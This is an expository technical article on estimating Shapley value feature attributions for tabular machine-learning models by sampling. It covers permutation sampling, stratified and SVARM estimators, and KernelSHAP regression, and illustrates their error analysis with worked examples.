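# Estimating Shapley values by sampling for tabular machine-learning models, and how accurate the feature attributions are

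## What a Shapley attribution is and why it has to be estimated

A Shapley attribution is a number that credits one input feature of a machine-learning model with part of one prediction. Suppose a model takes a row of census data, such as age, education and hours worked, and returns the probability that the person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. For one person it returns 0.80, while its average prediction over everyone is 0.25. The attributions divide the difference of 0.55 among the features, and features that lowered the prediction get negative attributions.

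The method works with almost any model. It requires only a predictor f, a trained function that takes a row of d feature values and returns a number. The analyst must be able to query f with rows she constructs, but she does not need access to its internals.

The Shapley rule for dividing credit among features comes from cooperative game theory and gives only one answer once the game is fixed. Computing it exactly requires the predictor's output for every subset of the features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. For most predictors, people therefore estimate the division from a sample.

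### The game and the formula

A cooperative game consists of a set N of d players and a function v that gives, for every subset S of the players, the amount S would earn without the others. Such a subset is a coalition. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the picture of a company whose profit depends on which employees come in that day. The problem is what to pay each of them when everybody has turned up. Lloyd Shapley's answer rests on axioms about the share φᵢ that goes to player i, and modern accounts list four:

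- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅), so nothing is left over.
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, the two players get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player whose arrival never changes v gets 0.
- Linearity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two, and multiplying v by a constant multiplies the shares by it.

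Shapley himself used only three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* sets out. His efficiency axiom applies to any coalition T where players outside T never change the value of a coalition by joining it, and it requires the members of T to share exactly v(T). Adding one outsider to T gives another such coalition with the same value, so the outsider's share must be 0, and the dummy axiom follows from efficiency.

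Exactly one formula satisfies the axioms:

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The right-hand bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S, the amount by which v changes when i joins. The left-hand bracket is a weight, and it looks less arbitrary if one imagines the players arriving one at a time in random order. There are |S|! ways to order the members of S ahead of i and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to order everyone else behind, out of d! orderings in all. The weight is therefore the probability that i arrives to find exactly the members of S already there. By this counting argument, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write out in full, the same share is an average over orderings:

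φᵢ = (1/d!) × Σ over all orderings π of [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ], where P is the set of players ahead of i in π

Splitting a game into interactions shows why the axioms allow only one answer. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) defines the interaction I(W) as what the set W adds beyond what its smaller subsets already account for. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally, giving every member of W a share of I(W)/|W|. In a game where a coalition earns a fixed amount if it contains all of W and nothing otherwise, the dummy axiom gives players outside W nothing, symmetry makes the members' shares equal, and efficiency makes the shares add up to that amount. Every game with v(∅) = 0 is a sum of such games, so by linearity the axioms determine the attributions in every such game.

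### From a prediction to a game

To apply Shapley values to a model f, we treat its features as the players. The model needs a complete row, but a coalition S supplies only some of the values, so the analyst must choose a value function v(S) that defines the output when only the features in S are known. When all the features are known, v(N) = f(x), the prediction for the row x. When none are known, v(∅) is usually the average prediction. By the efficiency property, the attributions add up to the difference between v(N) and v(∅).

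Values for the absent features come from background data, a set of n rows b₁, …, bₙ that the analyst often draws from the training set. The marginal value function fills the absent features from their overall distribution and ignores the known values:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_{N∖S}) ], which the average (1/n) Σₖ f(x_S, bₖ,_{N∖S}) over the background rows approximates

The conditional value function fills them from their distribution given the known values:

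v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here x_S stands for the known part of the row and X for a random row from the population. Many papers call the marginal version interventional and the conditional version observational. The two versions differ when features are correlated. In the simplest marginal case, the background is a single row, called the baseline, and computing v(S) takes one model query.

The Shapley value considers every coalition because hiding one feature at a time can miss a feature's contribution when another feature is enough to produce the same prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with the expression 1 OR 1. Hiding either input alone leaves the result at 1, so both inputs would get a contribution of 0, although together they are the entire reason for the output. If a hidden input is instead treated as equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected result is 3/4 with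 both inputs hidden and 1 with either one known. The Shapley value divides the difference of 1/4 equally, giving each input 1/8.

Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, dates the Shapley value to 1953 and calls it central to cooperative game theory, with applications to economic and political models. In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to the individual predictions of any classifier, drawing absent values uniformly from each feature's range. They proposed random sampling because the exact computation grows exponentially with the number of features. An earlier version of their method required training a new classifier for every subset of features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, which appeared in print in 2014, also covered regression models and replaced the uniform draw with a conditional expectation.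 Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. They showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form, and that within this form only Shapley values combine three properties: the attributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every coalition. Lundberg and Lee also defined v(S) as a conditional expectation. But to compute it, both they and Štrumbelj and Kononenko assumed independent features, which turns the conditional value function into the marginal one, so the computed attributions could differ from the ones they had defined.

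### A game with eight coalitions

Let f = x1 + x2·x3, let the row to explain be (1, 1, 1), and set every absent feature to 0. Three features give eight coalitions:

| Coalition S | Row passed to f | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| {1} | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| {2} | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| {3} | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| {1, 3} | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| {2, 3} | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (1, 1, 1) | 2 |

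Feature 1 raises v by 1 whichever coalition it joins, so φ₁ = 1. For feature 2 the answer depends on whether feature 3 is already present. With d = 3 the weights are 1/3 for joining the empty set, 1/6 for joining either single feature, and 1/3 for joining the other two. The four marginal contributions of feature 2 are 0 (to ∅), 0 (to {1}), 1 (to {3}) and 1 (to {1, 3}). Hence

φ₂ = (1/3)·0 + (1/6)·0 + (1/6)·1 + (1/3)·1 = 0.5

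and by symmetry φ₃ = 0.5. The exact Shapley values are (1, 0.5, 0.5), and their sum is v(N) − v(∅) = 2.

Averaging over orderings gives the same result with less arithmetic. Feature 2 contributes 1 when feature 3 comes before it and 0 otherwise. Feature 3 comes before it in three of the six orderings, so feature 2's average contribution is 1/2. The game can also be written as the sum of two effects of size 1, one from feature 1 alone and one from features 2 and 3 jointly. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally between features 2 and 3.

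### What the exact answer costs

Eight queries take almost no time, but the number of coalitions grows as 2^d, and the marginal value function requires one query per background row for every coalition. The table assumes 100 background rows and a predictor that processes a million queries per second, though many models are slower.

| Features d | Coalitions 2^d | Queries for one prediction | Time |
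|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 100,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 107 billion | 30 hours |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 1.3 × 10^32 | 4 × 10^18 years |

All d attributions use the same coalition values, so this computation covers every feature in one row. An analyst who wants to explain 10,000 customers has to repeat it 10,000 times. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, and many ordinary tables are wider. Of the three tables on which Chen and colleagues tested estimators, one has 10 features, but the others have 79 and 280. Computing Shapley values for an arbitrary game is also NP-hard, which means that computer scientists expect no algorithm, including one that rearranges the sum, to solve every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with d.

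### Models with a known answer

Some predictors have enough structure to escape the enumeration, provided that the analyst can look inside them. In a linear model f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, switching feature i from absent to known changes the marginal value function by βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's mean in the background data. The other features make no difference to that change. Every marginal contribution of i is the same number, and so is their average:

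φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example f = 2x1 − 3x2 + 4, with both features uniform between −1 and 1. At x1 = 1/2 and x2 = 1/3, the attributions are 1 and −1. They sum to 0, so the prediction equals the model's average, 4.

Exact Shapley values take more work to compute for decision trees. Suppose there is a single background row b. A coalition S produces a mixed row, with the features in S taken from x and the rest from b, and this row reaches a given leaf only if it passes every split on the way down. For each feature on that path, if only the value from x passes, the feature has to be in S; if only the value from b passes, it has to be out; if both pass, the feature doesn't affect whether the row reaches the leaf; and if neither passes, no coalition reaches the leaf. Each leaf is therefore a small game whose closed-form solution depends only on how many features have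 to be in S and how many have to be out. By linearity, the attributions for a forest or a boosted ensemble are sums over leaves and trees, averaged over background rows. Interventional TreeSHAP, which Chen and colleagues describe, computes them in time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of background rows. It gives the exact Shapley values under the marginal value function, without sampling.

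An older algorithm, from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), uses a different value function. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of data rows that went that way. It tracks all coalitions at once by recording what proportion of them reaches each leaf, separately for each coalition size because the Shapley weight depends on |S|. For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, the running time is of order T·L·D². *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives the order for direct enumeration as T·L·d·2^d. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) uses polynomial arithmetic to reduce the exact computation to linear time. The results are exact for the value function defined by the branch weights, which only approximates the conditional value function.

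These algorithms also provide exact values for testing sampling methods. Chen and colleagues trained boosted ensembles of 100 trees on their three data sets and computed the true attributions with Interventional TreeSHAP. They then treated the same ensembles as black boxes and measured the mean squared error of each sampling method. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had earlier computed exact values by brute force, on synthetic data sets with at most eight features. Both kinds of test are sound but somewhat narrow. A test on boosted trees measures accuracy only on the games that boosted trees generate, and for an ordinary neural network with 79 inputs there are usually no exact values to check against.

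### Why two reported numbers can differ

Two analysts can explain the same prediction from the same model and still report different attributions for a feature. Chen and colleagues classify the many published algorithms by how they remove features and how they handle the large number of coalitions. It helps to divide feature removal further into the choice of the value function v and how accurately v is computed.

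Changing the value function, including the population that the background data represent, changes the question the attributions answer, so the resulting differences are not errors. Suppose that in the small game above an absent x2 takes the value 1 instead of 0, and everything else stays the same. Learning the value of feature 2 then changes nothing, and the exact attributions move from (1, 0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0, 1). Both sets are correct for the value functions that produced them. Software packages can disagree for the same reason, though the cause is less visible. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) point out in *Shapley Values* that TreeSHAP usually disagrees with the sampling methods because it uses a conditional value function derived from the tree, while they typically use the marginal one, so taking more samples will not remove the disagreement.

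The value v(S) is defined as an expectation over a population, but the analyst has only some of the population's rows, so the computed value can be wrong. Suppose that an absent x3 is 0 or 1 with equal odds, while the other absent features stay at 0. The true v({2}) is 0.5. Ten background rows could easily contain three ones or seven, which would give a computed value of 0.3 or 0.7, and evaluating more coalitions would not correct it. For the marginal value function, this error averages zero over random draws of the rows and shrinks as the number of rows grows. The conditional value function is harder to estimate because few rows or none will match the known values exactly, and the usual remedies introduce their own bias. If the analyst defines the background as her 100 rows, the marginal version has no error of this kind, but her attributions then describe a comparison with only those rows.

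Sampling algorithms try to control the part of the error that comes from evaluating only some coalitions. In the small game, using only the ordering 1, 2, 3 would credit feature 2 with 0 and feature 3 with 1, because feature 3 is added last and completes the product. The attributions would still sum to 2, so checking the total would not reveal the error. Averaging over more orderings brings both figures towards 0.5. The speed of convergence depends on how the algorithm picks coalitions and how strongly the features interact.

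## Estimating by averaging over random orderings and random coalitions

An attribution is an average over all d! orderings of the features, so a random sample of orderings can estimate it, much as a poll estimates an election result. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, developed this into a method for cooperative games in general. For a predictor, the method is called permutation sampling and has four steps:

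1. Draw an ordering of the d features at random, with every ordering equally likely.
2. Take a row from the background data and query the predictor on it.
3. Go through the features in the drawn order. At each one, replace the background value with the explained row's value, query the predictor again, and record the change in output as that feature's contribution.
4. Repeat with new orderings, and average each feature's recorded changes.

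In the small game f = x1 + x2·x3, suppose the sampled ordering is 3, 1, 2. Changing the features from 0 to 1 in that order gives the rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), with outputs 0, 0, 1 and 2. Feature 3 therefore gets 0, and features 1 and 2 each get 1.

One pass takes d + 1 model queries and updates the estimate for every feature. Handling each feature separately would take 2d queries, but a pass uses each intermediate row twice, as the "after" row for one feature and the "before" row for the next. The contributions from a pass therefore sum to exactly the prediction for the explained row minus the prediction for the background row, because every intermediate output is added once and subtracted once. If every pass uses the same background row, averaging preserves this sum, so the estimates satisfy the efficiency axiom however few orderings are drawn.

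### A fresh background row for each ordering

With 100 background rows, each evaluation of v takes 100 queries, so a pass over 50 features takes 5,100 queries. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 algorithm avoids this by sampling the background row along with the ordering. To estimate the attribution of feature i, it draws a random ordering and a random background row w, then builds two rows that differ only in feature i. Both rows take their values from the explained row for features before i in the ordering, and from w for features after it. The difference between the model's outputs for the two rows is one sample, and the estimate is the average of many samples.

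A single row gives a poor estimate of v(S), but the noise averages out along with the noise from the orderings. In the variant of the small game where an absent x3 is 0 or 1 with equal odds, feature 2 contributes 1 if feature 3 comes before it or if the drawn row has x3 = 1, and 0 otherwise. The chance of a 1 is 3/4, which is also the exact attribution. One sample has a variance of 0.1875, of which 0.0625 comes from the choice of ordering and 0.125 from the choice of row. With a background of 100 rows, half of them with x3 = 1, averaging over the whole background at every step would cut the variance to a third but require a hundred times as many queries. Using that many queries for new orderings with new rows would cut the variance to a hundredth.

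The exception is a model in which the ordering hardly matters. In a linear model, for example, all the variance comes from the choice of background rows, so one pass that averages over the entire background gives the exact Shapley values.

Combining the fresh row with the full pass takes d + 1 queries of f per pass. The estimates then add up to the prediction minus the average output on the rows drawn, which is close to v(N) − v(∅) but usually not equal to it. The gap is larger in the one-feature-at-a-time version because each feature has its own orderings and rows. Chen and colleagues recommend dividing the gap equally among the features. This brings the estimates closer to the exact values in Euclidean distance, because the exact values lie on the plane of attributions that sum to v(N) − v(∅), and equal division moves the estimates to the nearest point on that plane.

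Working on one feature at a time has the advantage of letting the analyst choose how to divide her queries among the features. In their later paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko first took a minimum number of samples for every feature to estimate each variance, then gave every further sample to the feature whose expected error it would reduce the most. In their tests, this adaptive rule helped much more than replacing the random numbers with an evenly spread Sobol sequence. It is most useful in wide tables where many features barely affect the prediction, because a full pass uses a query on each of those features every time.

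### How far the estimate strays

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible samples equals the exact Shapley value φᵢ. For a fixed ordering, the expected change over random background rows is v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P), where P is the set of features ahead of i. All d! orderings are equally likely, so averaging over them gives φᵢ. An average of n such changes has the same expected value. This holds even if the model is not smooth or the features are dependent, as long as the analyst wants the marginal value function.

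The n passes are independent, so the central limit theorem applies. If σᵢ² is the variance of a single recorded change for feature i, then as n grows

√n (φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ) → N(0, σᵢ²)

and the standard error of the estimate is σᵢ/√n. The analyst can estimate σᵢ from the changes she has already recorded. Mayer and Wüthrich state the theorem for all features jointly, in a version that follows each ordering with its reverse.

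In the small game with the zero baseline, a random ordering gives feature 2 either 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the variance of a single change is 0.25 and the standard error over n orderings is 0.5/√n, or 0.05 at n = 100. A typical run of 100 orderings would put the attribution of feature 2 between 0.45 and 0.55, and about one run in twenty would miss the true value of 0.5 by more than 0.1. Feature 1 gets 1 in every ordering, so its estimate has no error. The estimates for features 2 and 3 always sum to 1, so if one is 0.46, the other is 0.54. Mayer and Wüthrich prove more generally that when v is a sum of parts that share no features, a single ordering gives each part its correct total, and only the division within a part remains uncertain.

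Sampling is not worthwhile in a game with eight coalitions, since 100 orderings take up to 400 evaluations and the exact calculation takes eight. But the number of features does not appear in the formula for the standard error. If x2·x3 were one term in a model with 100 features, and x2 and x3 interacted with no other features, 100 orderings would still give a standard error of 0.05, using 10,100 evaluations instead of 10^30.

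For a classifier that returns a probability, a single change lies between −1 and 1, so its variance is at most 1. Actual variances are smaller. Štrumbelj and Kononenko measured them for eight types of model on 23 data sets, with 50,000 samples per feature. The largest variance for any one feature ranged from 0.03 to 0.44 across data sets and was highest on synthetic tables with sharp logical rules. The variance per feature was low in wide tables. It averaged about 0.001 on a heart arrhythmia table with 279 features, even for the model that was hardest to explain. The sum of the variances over all features did not exceed 1.62 on any data set.

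### Splitting the sample by coalition size

A random ordering leaves to chance how many features come ahead of feature i. Each number from 0 to d − 1 is equally likely, so the Shapley value is also a plain average over sizes:

φᵢ = (1/d) × Σ over ℓ = 0, …, d − 1 of [ average marginal contribution of i to coalitions of size ℓ ]

The analyst can use stratified sampling, which estimates each of the d averages separately and then combines them. This removes the part of the variance that comes from differences between coalition sizes. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (Maleki et al., 2013) uses stratified sampling to tighten its error bounds.

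In the small game, feature 2 contributes 0 to the empty coalition and 1 to the coalition of the other two features. Its contribution varies only at size 1, where it is 0 when added to feature 1 and 1 when added to feature 3. Spreading n samples evenly over the coalition sizes reduces the variance of the estimate from 0.25/n to 0.083/n. If the analyst knew that sizes 0 and 2 needed only one sample each, she could use the rest for size 1 and bring the variance close to 0.028/n.

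The analyst doesn't know the variances in advance and has to spend part of the budget estimating them. In 2017 Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues, in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*, chose the best allocation across sizes and reported gains of around 30% on average, much less than in the small game. The comparison by number of samples also leaves out the fact that each sample serves one feature at one size and takes two evaluations, so the analyst gives up the shared rows of a full pass.

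### Averaging coalition values instead of changes

Permutation sampling gets one contribution per feature out of d + 1 evaluations. Another family of estimators gets more out of each evaluation by averaging coalition values instead of changes. Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, start by splitting the Shapley value into two averages:

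φᵢ = E[ v(S ∪ {i}) ] − E[ v(S) ]

Here S is a random coalition without i, drawn with the Shapley weights. The two averages can use different samples of S. The value of a coalition that contains 20 features can be used in the left-hand average for each of those features.

The SVARM algorithm alternates between two kinds of draw. In the first, it picks a size s with probability proportional to 1/s, picks a random coalition of that size, evaluates it, and adds the value to the left-hand average of every member. In the second, it picks the size with probability proportional to 1/(d − s) and adds the value to the right-hand average of every feature outside the coalition. Larger coalitions are more likely to contain any given feature, and these probabilities correct for that. Among the draws that include feature i, the other members are distributed exactly according to the Shapley weights, so the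 estimate is unbiased.

Feature i belongs to a coalition of the first kind with probability 1/H_d, where H_d = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d. For 100 features H_d is about 5.2, so one evaluation updates about 19 features on average. The algorithm uses 2d evaluations to give every average a starting value. With a coalition budget of m, the variance satisfies

Var(φ̂ᵢ) ≤ [ 2H_d / (m − 2d) ] × (σᵢ⁺² + σᵢ⁻²)

where σᵢ⁺² and σᵢ⁻² are the variances of v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S). Since H_d grows like the logarithm of d, Kolpaczki and colleagues give the order of the error as log d/(m − d), against d/m for permutation sampling, and call this a significant improvement.

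That comparison treats all the variances as constants, which favours SVARM. In permutation sampling, the variance is that of the change in output caused by one feature, and it usually shrinks as the output depends on more features, as the arrhythmia table shows. SVARM's variance is that of a whole coalition's value, which need not shrink. In a model with 100 features that each raise the output by 0.01 regardless of the others, permutation sampling is exact after one pass of 101 evaluations. For SVARM, the value of a random coalition is anywhere between 0 and 1 depending on its size, and σᵢ⁺² + σᵢ⁻² is about 0.17. With 10,000 evaluations, the bound allows a standard error of 0.013, which is larger than the true attribution of 0.01.

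Grouping by size solves this particular problem. Stratified SVARM keeps a separate average for each feature, each size, and whether the feature is in the coalition. A coalition of size s then updates all d features at once, the members in one set of averages and the non-members in the other. The algorithm evaluates all coalitions of sizes 1, d − 1 and d outright, because there are only 2d + 1 of them. Its variance bound contains only the variances within a size:

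Var(φ̂ᵢ) ≤ [ 2 log d / (d·m′) ] × Σ over ℓ = 1, …, d − 3 of ( σ⁺ᵢ,ℓ² + σ⁻ᵢ,ℓ₊₁² )

Here m′ is the budget left after a start-up phase of order d log d evaluations, and ℓ is the number of other features present in σ⁺ and the coalition size in σ⁻. In the model with 100 equal features, all coalitions of the same size have the same value, so the bound is zero. The stratified version needs memory of order d² because it stores an average for every feature at every size. In Kolpaczki and colleagues' experiments on three synthetic games and three prediction tasks, plain SVARM rarely matched the stratified version.

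### Why reuse can raise the error

Each sampled coalition can also update the estimate for every feature without keeping separate averages. A feature's Shapley value is a weighted sum of coalition values v(S), where the coefficient is positive if the feature is in S and negative if it is not. The analyst can therefore draw coalitions from any distribution that gives a positive probability to every coalition with a non-zero coefficient, multiply each value by its coefficient, divide by the probability of drawing that coalition, and average the results. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, call this maximum sample reuse, a name from earlier work on a related index, the Banzhaf value.

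The unbiased form of KernelSHAP, which Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, derived from a regression problem, turns out to be an estimator of this type. It draws a size s between 1 and d − 1 with probability proportional to 1/(s(d − s)), then a random coalition of that size. Multiplying out its matrices gives

φ̂ᵢ = [ v(N) − v(∅) ]/d + (2H_{d−1}/m) × Σₖ v(Sₖ) × ( 1[i ∈ Sₖ] − |Sₖ|/d )

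where 1[i ∈ Sₖ] is 1 if feature i belongs to the k-th coalition and 0 otherwise, and m leaves out the two evaluations for v(N) and v(∅). The estimate starts from an equal split of the total. Each coalition with a positive value then moves credit from the features outside it to the features inside it. For any one coalition these shifts cancel over the features, so the estimates satisfy efficiency exactly.

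Each shift is proportional to v(Sₖ) itself. Witter and colleagues point out that the variance of maximum sample reuse therefore depends on v(S)², while the variance of an estimator built on changes in v depends on [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]², which is generally much smaller. Permutation sampling subtracts the values of two neighbouring coalitions, so whatever contributes equally to both cancels. Maximum sample reuse subtracts the values of coalitions that may have little in common, and relies on averaging to cancel differences that aren't due to i.

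Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, give the exact error of such estimators. With the best sampling distribution, the expected squared error summed over all features is

( d × D × E[v(S)²] − C ) / m

where D = ( Σ over s = 1, …, d − 1 of 1/√(s(d − s)) )² and C does not depend on the budget. D equals 2 for three features and about 8.1 for 100, and it never exceeds π². With three features the best distribution is also the one that KernelSHAP uses, so the small game allows a direct comparison. The table gives the summed squared error multiplied by m, the number of evaluations besides v(∅) and v(N). The last two columns show what happens after adding a constant to the value of every coalition, which leaves all exact Shapley values unchanged.

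| Estimator | v as given | v + 10 | v − 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 3.83 | 683.83 | 1.17 |

In this game, the error of unbiased KernelSHAP is almost four times as large as that of permutation sampling, even though it updates each feature with every evaluation and permutation sampling updates each feature once for every two new evaluations. Adding 10 to every coalition's value makes the error hundreds of times as large. This matters for a model that predicts house prices, for example, where every coalition's value is several hundred thousand dollars and the features change it by a few thousand. Subtracting a suitable constant from v before sampling removes most of the extra error. The best constant is the average of v over the sampling distribution, which is 2/3 in this game.

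For larger d the comparison depends on the model. With 100 features, permutation sampling has the lower summed error as long as the variances of the changes add up to less than about eight times the average of v(S)². In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's four datasets with more than 30 features, the highest total variance for any model ranged from 0.28 to 1.36. If a classifier's coalition values are around 0.5, eight times their average square is about 2, so reuse without correction would probably have the higher summed error on datasets like these. Strong interactions among many features could reverse the result by making the changes vary more.

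Subtracting a function that follows v more closely than a constant does, and whose Shapley values are easy to compute, leaves a smaller remainder to estimate by sampling. The original KernelSHAP benefits similarly because it fits an additive function to the sampled coalition values. Covert and Lee ran both the original and the unbiased form 250 times on one prediction from census income data. The original had almost no bias and clearly lower variance, and they recommend it for practical use.

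## Estimating by weighted regression on sampled coalitions

KernelSHAP computes the attributions by fitting an additive function of the coalition to v with a weighted regression. The function starts at v(∅) and adds a fixed amount φᵢ for each feature i in the coalition. An additive function cannot reproduce interactions, so even the best fit usually differs from v on many coalitions. But with the right weights on the errors, the fitted amounts are exactly the Shapley values.

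### The regression theorem

Take the weighted sum of squared misses over every coalition except ∅ and N:

Σ over all S with 0 < |S| < d of k(|S|) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ over i in S of φᵢ ]²

k(s) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

Here C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. The exact Shapley values are the only minimum of the sum under the constraint φ₁ + … + φ_d = v(N) − v(∅), which makes the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average prediction.

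*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) credits the theorem to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues. Lundberg and Lee arrived at it by way of LIME, an earlier explanation method that fits a linear function to the model's outputs around the explained row. LIME's designers had set the regression weights by rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would produce Shapley values. They noticed the connection to the 1988 result while preparing their paper. Their formula makes k infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces the fit to be exact at both and is equivalent to fixing the starting value at v(∅) and imposing the constraint on the sum.

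The theorem follows from the symmetry of the weights. Write each φᵢ as an equal share of the total plus a deviation. Since k depends only on a coalition's size, the equations for the deviations separate, one for each feature, and the solution is

φᵢ = [ v(N) − v(∅) ]/d + Σ over all S with 0 < |S| < d of [ d/(d − 1) ] × k(|S|) × ( 1[i ∈ S] − |S|/d ) × v(S)

If S has size s and contains i, the coefficient of v(S) simplifies to (s − 1)!(d − s)!/d!, which is the Shapley weight for i joining the other s − 1 members. If S does not contain i, the coefficient is −s!(d − s − 1)!/d!, which is the negative of the Shapley weight for i joining S. The solution is therefore the Shapley formula with its terms grouped by coalition instead of by marginal contribution.

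In the small game f = x1 + x2·x3, the weight k is 1/3 for all six intermediate coalitions, and the best fit is (1, 0.5, 0.5). This fit is exact for {1} and {2, 3} but too high by 0.5 for the other four, such as {2}, where it predicts 0.5 and v({2}) is 0. When the regression includes every coalition, a poor fit does not mean the attributions are wrong.

### KernelSHAP step by step

The full regression needs all 2^d coalition values, so KernelSHAP runs it on a sample:

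1. Compute v(∅) and v(N).
2. Draw a size s between 1 and d − 1 with probability proportional to 1/(s(d − s)), then draw a coalition of that size at random. Repeat this m times.
3. Evaluate v for every coalition drawn. A coalition that comes up again needs no new queries.
4. Fit the attributions by least squares under the constraint on their sum.

The fit in step 4 gives every draw equal weight because step 2 already draws each coalition with probability proportional to its kernel weight. Applying the weights again would count them twice. To enforce the constraint, the analyst can replace φ_d with the required total minus the other attributions, then run an ordinary regression with d − 1 unknowns.

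Suppose the sample from the small game contains only {1} and {1, 2}, both with value 1. The fit passes through both points and gives (1, 0, 1), the same answer as the single ordering 1, 2, 3. Adding {1, 3} and {2, 3}, which also have value 1, changes the estimate to (0.8, 0.6, 0.6). Adding {2} and {3} makes it exact. The estimate for feature 1 therefore starts at its true value of 1 and temporarily falls to 0.8, although feature 1 adds 1 to every coalition. This could not happen in permutation sampling, because every ordering gives feature 1 the correct amount. In the regression, errors in fitting the product x2·x3 affect the estimate for feature 1 until the sample balances them out.

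If v has no interactions, a linear model can fit it without error, so KernelSHAP is exact once the sample contains enough different coalitions to determine the d − 1 unknowns.

The sampling rule strongly favours very small and very large coalitions. For ten features, the shares are as follows:

| Coalition sizes | Number of coalitions | Kernel weight of each | Share of KernelSHAP's draws | Share if all sizes are equally likely |
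|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 20 | 0.1000 | 39.3% | 22.2% |
| 2 and 8 | 90 | 0.0125 | 22.1% | 22.2% |
| 3 and 7 | 240 | 0.0036 | 16.8% | 22.2% |
| 4 and 6 | 420 | 0.0018 | 14.7% | 22.2% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0014 | 7.1% | 11.1% |

With 10 features, coalitions of size 1 and 9 make up 39% of the draws, although they are only 20 of the 1,022 coalitions. With 100 features, coalitions of size 1 and 99 still make up about 20% of the draws, compared with 2% if all sizes were equally likely.

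### The error in large samples

Covert and Lee could show that KernelSHAP converges to the exact values, but not how fast. Its regression divides one random quantity by another, which makes the variance hard to work out. They observed in experiments that the variance shrank in proportion to 1/m. Mayer and Wüthrich later proved this. For any v that is not additive, as m grows,

√m (φ̂ − φ) → N(0, J⁻¹ I J⁻¹)

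for the first d − 1 attributions, and the last one follows by subtraction. To define the two matrices, let x_S be the vector with entries 1[i ∈ S] − 1[d ∈ S], and let r(S) be the amount by which the best additive fit misses v(S). Then J is the average of x_S x_Sᵀ over the sampling distribution, and I is the average of r(S)² x_S x_Sᵀ. J depends only on the number of features, so the model affects the error only through the misses.

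Summing the variances over all features gives a simpler expression. With R_s for the average of r(S)² over all coalitions of size s, the expected squared error in a large sample is about

( 2H_{d−1}/m ) × ( R₁ + R₂ + … + R_{d−1} )

where H_{d−1} = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1). In the small game R₁ and R₂ are both 1/6 and 2H₂ is 3, so the error is 1.00/m. Permutation sampling has the same total, and unbiased KernelSHAP almost four times as much. Adding a constant to every coalition's value does not change the misses, so it leaves KernelSHAP's error as it was, unlike that of the unbiased form. The total does not tell the whole story, however. With 100 sampled coalitions, KernelSHAP has a standard error of 0.04 for feature 1 and 0.065 for features 2 and 3. Permutation sampling has 0 and 0.07.

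Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, explain the difference between the two forms of KernelSHAP with a formula that covers both. In each, the leading part of the error depends on v(S) − h(S), where h is a surrogate, a simpler function that stands in for v. For the original KernelSHAP, h is the best additive fit. For the unbiased form, h is zero, so all of v(S) contributes to the noise. In Covert and Lee's tests on 100 predictions from each of four data sets, the unbiased form needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original to reach the same mean squared error.

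The disadvantage of the original form is that it can't be called strictly unbiased. Mayer and Wüthrich point out that the sample may, by chance, contain too few different coalitions to determine the attributions. The regression then has no unique solution, so the estimator has no well-defined average. This is mostly a technicality. In the small game, a sample of ten draws fails to determine the attributions only if every draw is the same coalition or its complement, which happens about once in 20,000 samples.

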